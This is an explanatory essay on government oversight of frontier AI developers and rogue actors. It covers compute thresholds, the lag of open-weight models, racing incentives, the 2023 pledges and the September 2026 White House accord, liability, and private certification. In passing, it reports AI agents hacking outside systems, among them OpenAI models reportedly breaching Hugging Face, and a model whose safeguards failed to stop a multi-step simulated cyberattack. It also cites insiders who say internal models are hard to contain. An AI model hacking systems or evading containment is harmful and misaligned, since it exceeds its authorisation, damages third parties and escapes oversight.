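# Government oversight of AI companies and rogue actors as a condition for controlling advanced AI

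## Who builds advanced AI, who might misuse it, and what oversight means

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's legal power to learn what AI developers are doing, set conditions on their work and enforce those conditions. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many proposals to slow, steer or stop the development of these models rest on the assumption that a government can make companies comply and can find and stop rogue actors. Rogue actors are people or organisations that develop, obtain or use dangerous AI outside the rules, not AI systems that misbehave. How reliable this assumption is depends first on how companies make these models and on what it takes to copy or run one.

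### Making a model and running one

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which fix the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Training sets these weights; no programmer writes them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run this material through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Post-training follows, with less computing and more human labour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it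 as the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like it because they can set a numerical compute threshold above which legal duties apply. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) cites two thresholds: 10^26 operations in a 2023 US executive order, since repealed, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act.

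Chips that share a training run must constantly exchange their adjustments to the model, so developers pack them into enormous single sites. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 it was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips usually used as the unit of comparison.

Running one copy of a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a frontier training run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top downloadable models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Serving the public requires many copies and far more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*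 (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its 2025 computing power for inference and the rest for research and training. A government that monitors large data centres may therefore notice a frontier training run or a commercial service, but it is unlikely to notice a small group running one copy.

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold, which shows how poorly anyone can measure it. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index after training that Epoch estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months later, scored 148 with about an eleventh as much training compute, though Epoch marks its GPT-5 compute estimate as speculative.

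### The developers and those behind them

Few organisations work at the frontier. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other American developers and DeepSeek and Moonshot as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's list of top developers adds SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. At the end of 2025, the five companies that Epoch tracks each had access to the computing power of between 600,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, by its median estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a regulator can question those providers too.

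Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers use these closed models over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one matters a great deal for oversight, because it is roughly how long a government has before no company can control a new capability.

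The most recent measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days since a public closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. For hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found little further narrowing by October.

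Three to eight months is a fair summary, but these comparisons include only released models. Companies also use models in their own work, with or without a public release, which is called internal deployment. As Raschka points out, they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best model is therefore probably further ahead of the best downloadable one than any public index can show.

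### Four kinds of rogue actor

A company that breaks the rules while operating under its own name already has the chips, staff and money it needs. It could get away with training a model past a legal limit, skipping a required test or hiding a bad result if nobody outside found out, and keeping such things secret is not hard at present. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that policymakers know little about how developers build and test advanced models, especially those deployed internally, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges this lack of outside knowledge about its own industry. But such a company also has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of a court, so a regulator that learns the facts has many ways to enforce the rules.

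A developer that hides, or moves to a country without such rules, loses those advantages and has to rebuild them. It needs thousands of chips that appear in no official record, electricity to run them and engineers willing to join. Barnett describes several routes: smuggling hardware, using chips in military sites that states will not open to inspection, and spreading a training run over many clusters, each too small to attract monitoring. These routes are difficult because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and because so few researchers can advance the frontier that others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. Neither obstacle is permanent, since better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster a hidden project needs.

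Such a developer can save further effort through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers, so the developer doesn't need to steal its weights. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot works openly in China and publishes under its own name, so whether it is "outside the rules" depends on whose rules are meant.

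Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to train the model. They need a way into the developer's systems, or an insider, and then a few chips to run it. Developers routinely spread copies of the weights over many chips during training and save intermediate versions, so a thief has more than one file to target. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that every copy of a model is gone. A government can therefore punish the theft but can hardly be sure that it has eliminated every stolen copy.

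A criminal or terrorist who only wants to use a model needs the least, either an account with a company whose safeguards he can get around or a model he can download. Criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. This is far from proof that it could break into a defended company, because the testers gave it initial access and the network had no active defenders. Biological or chemical weapons would also require materials and laboratory work, and the *International AI Safety Report* says it is difficult to assess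 how much those physical barriers still hold people back.

### Oversight as a chain of five tasks

Anderljung and Korinek divide the regulation of frontier models into three building blocks: standards, visibility for regulators, and compliance. For the purpose of finding weak points it helps to cut the work finer. A government that wants to control frontier AI has to:

1. decide which developers, models and activities the rules cover;
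2. learn the facts about them;
3. judge whether the risk is acceptable;
4. stop what is not, by a stop order (a binding instruction to halt the training, use or supply of a model) or by refusing permission;
5. punish those who disobey.

If one step of oversight fails, the later steps cannot work. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, which Epoch estimates was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall outside it. Its developer would not have to report to the regulator, the regulator would have nothing to assess, and no one could issue an order or a fine, however good the inspectors or severe the penalties. A whistleblower might still supply the facts, but the regulator would have no authority to act on them.

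Oversight can also fail at a later step. In January 2024, the US government had just required developers of the largest models to report on their plans and test results, which covered the first two tasks. But the law did not settle the fourth. Anderljung and Korinek observed that if the Department of Commerce learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the department could do.

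Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it, so the developer must come forward and make its case, and delay keeps the model off the market. Under an ordinary prohibition, delay favours the developer because the regulator must first discover a problem and then intervene. Anderljung and Korinek favour putting the burden of proof on companies for the riskiest systems, partly because industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. Licensing does not stop someone who develops a model without applying.

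A state that cannot punish companies will also learn less from them, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to report honestly. Each kind of rogue actor also weakens a different link in the chain. A hidden developer makes the second task fail. The authorities may know about a foreign developer but have no power to give it orders. The law usually covers a criminal who runs downloaded weights, since many harmful uses of AI are already crimes, but no supplier can switch the model off.

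### Three aims that need different amounts of control

The most modest aim is to reduce harm from released models. A government can require tests and safeguards before release, have suppliers screen and monitor their customers, and make companies liable for damage. None of this requires counting the world's chips. Barnett, whose concern is much stronger restraint, accepts that liability or reporting systems may not need comprehensive monitoring of training. The approach depends on the supplier keeping control of the model because, as AISI explains, once weights are public the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

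Slowing development means limiting how fast capabilities grow, which requires a regulator inside the company before there is any product to inspect. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. One measure he suggested was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles from Amodei's proposal, including risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on AI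 systems that build their own successors, and embedded evaluators, who are outside or government assessors working inside a company with continuing access.

A halt would require the most oversight. Barnett's version would ban training above a compute threshold and restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete. It would also move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and have states verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models unless those models were catastrophically dangerous.

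Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. This seems right for a government that wants high assurance against cheating. A brief slowdown among the leading companies could begin with much less, perhaps a few teams of inspectors, but other companies would keep advancing, and on the figures above the nearest would catch up in three to eight months. Catching up might take longer for developers that rely on distillation, because they need stronger models to copy and would have fewer of them. A slowdown that covers only the leaders would still be temporary, and extending it would mean applying it to developers who have not agreed to it.

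### Where binding law exists

The European Union's AI Act is a binding statute that imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and empowers the European Commission to enforce them. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but on 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls require permission to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and they forced the models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, says this is effectively licensing. The government's later "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.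 Some US states, including California and New York, have enacted their own safety and reporting duties. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to its public, including security assessments, but they exempt models that a developer keeps for its own research and use.

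## Why voluntary restraint may not be enough

With no federal statute on frontier models, American developers hold back largely by choice. The argument that governments should not rely on this has four premises:

1. A developer keeps most of the gain from moving fast, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster.
2. Competition punishes a developer that slows down to be careful.
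3. One developer that refuses to hold back can undo the restraint of all the others.
4. Only a state can compel that developer to stop.

Someone who accepts all four premises has a strong reason to want compulsory rules, if states can apply them competently. But each premise is true only under certain conditions.

### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of an accident that causes $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society loses from the early release unless customers gain at least $30 billion from having the model sooner.

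The company's calculation gives a different result because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Even if the courts took everything it had, a company of that size would have an expected loss of at most $14 billion, so it profits from releasing early. The valuation is the only real number in this example, but the two calculations differ whenever the possible damage far exceeds the company's value.

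Anthropic has told investors something similar about its own technology. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would gain from that valuation, while the risks would extend to everyone.

AI developers have their own reasons to avoid disaster. One could harm their executives and staff along with everyone else, and a company whose product injures its customers soon loses them. The argument that voluntary restraint may not be enough is therefore weak for frequent, visible harms to paying users, but strong for harms that are rare and very large, or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

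### How competition punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

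A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

If no team knows how able it or any other team is, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes its AI more likely to fail, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

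The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), no team knows any team's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, every team knows every team's ability | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), no team knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, every team knows every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

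These results describe a simplified race and are not forecasts. In the model, a team that causes a disaster gets nothing, like everyone else. The danger therefore comes from rivalry alone, without any externality, since a developer that would bear the full harm of its own mistake still takes risks to avoid losing.

A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, and companies can now see roughly where they stand against one another from public test scores. This is a reason for developers to report some facts to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another.

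The model assumes a single prize and a single winner, whereas real AI companies share a market. It also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest do not obviously require a state, since teams could become less hostile, merge, or agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow. But each team would still gain by quietly breaking such an agreement. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that companies that share safety information directly could breach antitrust rules, so even a voluntary arrangement may need the government's permission or an approved go-between.

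### One defector among many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known general account of how a few actors could endanger everyone. It holds that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. They also cannot reliably solve problems that require worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a destructive technology if they had it.

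Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis, and nobody knows whether AI is such a technology. If it were, ordinary regulation of a few large companies would not be enough, because the threat could come from anyone. The single-defector premise requires only that one capable developer could do serious damage that the others could not reverse, for instance by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

The risk that at least one developer breaks a voluntary agreement grows quickly with the number of developers. If each of *n* developers breaks it with probability 5%, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 23% for 5 developers and 92% for 50. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 50 developers, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable. The risk also grows with time: if each developer's risk is 5% per year, the chance that at least one of 5 developers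 defects within five years is 72%.

Developers' decisions are likely to move together rather than independently, because they face the same investors, news and rivals. If they always defected together or not at all, the chance of any defection would stay at 5% however many developers there were, but any defection would involve all of them. Depending on how their decisions are related, the chance that at least one defects could be anywhere from 5% to 25% for 5 developers, and from 5% to 100% for 50.

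One company's defection can also trigger others, since a company that held back only because its rivals did now has less reason to hold back. This has little effect on the chance of a first defection, but it makes a defection less likely to remain isolated. Developers also differ in how likely they are to defect. If four each have a 1% chance of defecting and a fifth has a 50% chance, the probability that at least one defects is 52%, nearly all of it due to the fifth. A regulator that can identify the least reliable developer could therefore reduce the risk more by watching it closely than by making the other four slightly more reliable.

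Actors can also defect with good intentions. In what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, several well-meaning actors each judge whether a step would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. The most optimistic actor then decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is badly wrong. The same formula applies, with 5% as the chance of an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each actor give weight to the group's judgement before acting alone. Companies could follow this advice without any law, but it would not stop a company that was not persuaded.

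### What only a state can do

Private parties have some power over a reluctant developer. Cloud companies could refuse to rent it chips, investors could withhold money, and staff could resign. But suppliers earn money from the customers they would have to refuse, and a developer that one supplier turns away can go to another. No private body can search an office, or compel a company that never agreed to its rules to hand over documents or stop training. So the fourth premise is nearly true within the territory a state controls.

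The possibility of government compulsion also affects what companies do voluntarily. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the top companies said in May that the companies were cooperating with a new White House effort and saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". If so, the record of voluntary restraint overstates how much restraint companies would show if they knew no government could force them.

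### How companies kept the pledges of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering areas including testing, information sharing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024.

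The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for model weight security, which matters most for preventing the theft of a dangerous model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

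The more important finding is that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their commitments. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them, and much of their wording was too vague to test. Wang and colleagues also could not establish whether the promises had changed what the companies did. Oversight therefore failed at the second of its five tasks, learning the facts, which leaves both defenders and critics of self-regulation with little evidence.

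Companies can also revise their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause is close to what the racing model predicts, which is that one company's precautions depend on those of its least careful rival.

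### The White House accord of September 2026

The main American attempt at self-regulation is now the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked into outside systems. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

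Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The one-page text does mention possible future laws or regulations, and both Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. One leader is to build a system for companies to warn the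 government early about breaches and hacks.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| What each company has promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
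| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with a timetable, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are more specific than those of 2023, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But they include no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company writes its own minimum standards, chooses the auditor and pays for the work, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A company that misses a date faces embarrassment and the White House's displeasure. That displeasure may be serious for a large government contractor, although it depends more on the president's mood than on any rule.

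The accord's other weakness is that its six signatories do not include any Chinese developer, or Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop models and rent out computing power. The accord also sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly. Even if all six companies kept every promise, the accord could reduce the harm from their models but would not slow any developer down.

### Doubts inside the companies

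Some of the people who know the most powerful AI models best do not trust their employers to hold back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources described these models as far ahead of the public ones and hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

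Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article does not say how many employees "many" means. It also contains evidence of voluntary restraint. The two companies have not released these models, despite the money they could earn from them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

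According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and that the testing then went ahead without the proper security checks.

A company can also hold back a release without holding back development. Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, but Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that did this could still use the models to write code and build the next one, and customers, independent testers and the public would know less about them.

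### Private governance with certified auditors

Some opponents of a central regulator accept that company promises are too weak and want to strengthen them by other means. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models.

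One argument for this arrangement is speed, since a legislature may take years to change a definition while developers update their models almost weekly. Private bodies could also pay for scarce technical staff and try different ways of checking compliance, and a bad method would affect only the developers that had chosen it. Ball would also have these bodies examine each developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally, so that it could not escape scrutiny by not releasing a model.

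Competition between certifiers could also reward leniency, since developers would choose their own certifier. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and relies on the government to authorise and oversee the certifiers. The proposal therefore needs a statute to create the certifiers and grant the legal protection, and courts that hold developers liable often enough to make that protection worth having. Because joining is voluntary, only the ordinary law would restrain a developer determined to defect.

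*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the chair of the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The libertarian Cato Institute has welcomed the accord as a path to such a standard, although *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) adds that questions about frontier governance remain open. A well-known self-regulatory organisation in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for brokers and can expel them. It is effective because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. Without such a law, a member expelled from an AI body could continue to operate.

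### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses the externality directly. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care, and the state does not have to decide which precautions are best. Insurance can apply that pressure before anything goes wrong, because an insurer has an interest in inspecting its clients and charging careless ones more.

American courts are starting to test whether a company is liable when its AI system acts autonomously. Duball describes a California class action that accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the system's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply. That uncertainty may make companies more cautious,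 but it also makes it hard for insurers to price coverage.

Liability works best when harms are frequent enough to learn from, small enough for the defendant to pay for, and easy to trace. An AI disaster may meet none of these conditions. In the earlier example, a company worth $1.4 trillion could pay at most 28% of $5 trillion in damage, and no verdict could restore lives or retrieve published weights. Insurers usually cap their payments and have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. For nuclear power, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to carry financial protection and limits their total liability. Compulsory insurance for AI would also need a statute, and even ordinary lawsuits rely on the state to decide cases and collect damages.

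### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea of a race towards a single decisive invention. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the use of AI in the economy. They argue that use spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect society to have decades to adapt.

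They also doubt that control over models is the right place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters and better computer security. They argue that attempts to keep AI in a few hands are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points that can fail. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. They think the pressure to cut corners varies by industry and would have regulators address it industry by industry.

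This view fits harms that arrive gradually through products. The recent run of AI discoveries weakens it less than one might expect. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model, for example, but that is little evidence of how fast hospitals or banks will adopt AI. Internal deployment is a harder problem for this view, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without the delays that slow a hospital. If Mills's sources are right that the strongest internal models are hard to contain, the danger may arise before ordinary adoption begins. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can control such systems with monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. Their argument therefore depends on developers using those measures, and it leaves open who would make them do so.

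The normal-technology approach also involves compulsion. Regulators enforce rules for medical devices, cars and banks with fines and bans. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to special control over the development of models.

### How far each alternative could go

Each alternative could help reduce harm from released models, the most modest of the three aims. They differ more in how much they could slow development, and none could halt it.

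| Approach | Reducing harm from released models | Slowing development | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Yes, among companies that keep them | Briefly, if the leaders agree on limits | Possibly an exemption from competition law |
| Certified private auditors | Yes, among developers that join | Only if certifiers set limits and developers stay | A statute, and courts that make the legal protection valuable |
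| Liability and insurance | Yes, for harms that are traceable and affordable | Indirectly, by making haste expensive | Courts, and a statute if insurance is to be compulsory |
| Normal technology | Yes, through resilience and rules for each industry | Not an aim | Existing regulators and the laws behind them |

A voluntary slowdown is the hardest case to judge. A handful of American companies lead the field, and several of their chief executives have said they want a slower pace, so they could conceivably agree to one. They might keep the agreement for some months, especially if each company let the others' inspectors in. But the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, so the number of developers able to break the agreement (*n* in the defection formula) would grow while it lasted.

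## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A law that replaces voluntary promises with duties has to define who it applies to. Most existing and proposed rules start with a compute threshold because training compute is a single number that a developer can largely calculate in advance.

### How to count training compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers call its weights parameters. They estimate training compute with a simple rule:

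training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so training it on roughly 30 trillion tokens took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

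A separate estimate of training compute uses the number of chips and how long they run. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job, so 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to train Llama 3.1. A cloud provider that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, can use this method to check the developer's figure.

Developers choose the model size, data and chips before pre-training starts, so they know roughly how much compute it will take. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on this. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's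 compute threshold. The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because a developer may continue it for as long as the model keeps improving.

The total also depends on which computing a rule counts. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention failed experiments or the computing used to generate artificial training data, though the preamble to the EU's act does include the latter. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's giant model appears to fall outside California's definition, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations.

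### Three lines, each ten times the last

Barnett bases his version of a halt on an international agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

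| | 10^24 (proposed ban) | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renting chips for one run at the line | $1.4 million | $14 million | $140 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10^25) | Above | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25, a speculative estimate) | Above | Above | Below |

The costs assume a price of $2 per H100 per hour and leave out staff, data and failed attempts. Many start-ups and some universities could afford a $1.4 million training run, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP would restrict organisations that have never worked near the frontier. Only a well-funded company can spend $140 million on a single run.

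Any compute threshold will cover some developers who use a lot of computing to train weak models and miss some who train stronger models with less. In the table, for example, the EU's presumption applies to Llama 3.1 but not to Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model that came out a year and a half later.

### How better methods lower the compute a model needs

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, that rate and the two extremes that Barnett cites imply:

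| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

To keep covering models with the same capability, lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold as fast as training becomes more efficient. At the sixfold annual rate, a ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, and a single H100 could do that much training in about four and a half months. No government could enforce a limit that low, which is why Barnett's plan also limits research.

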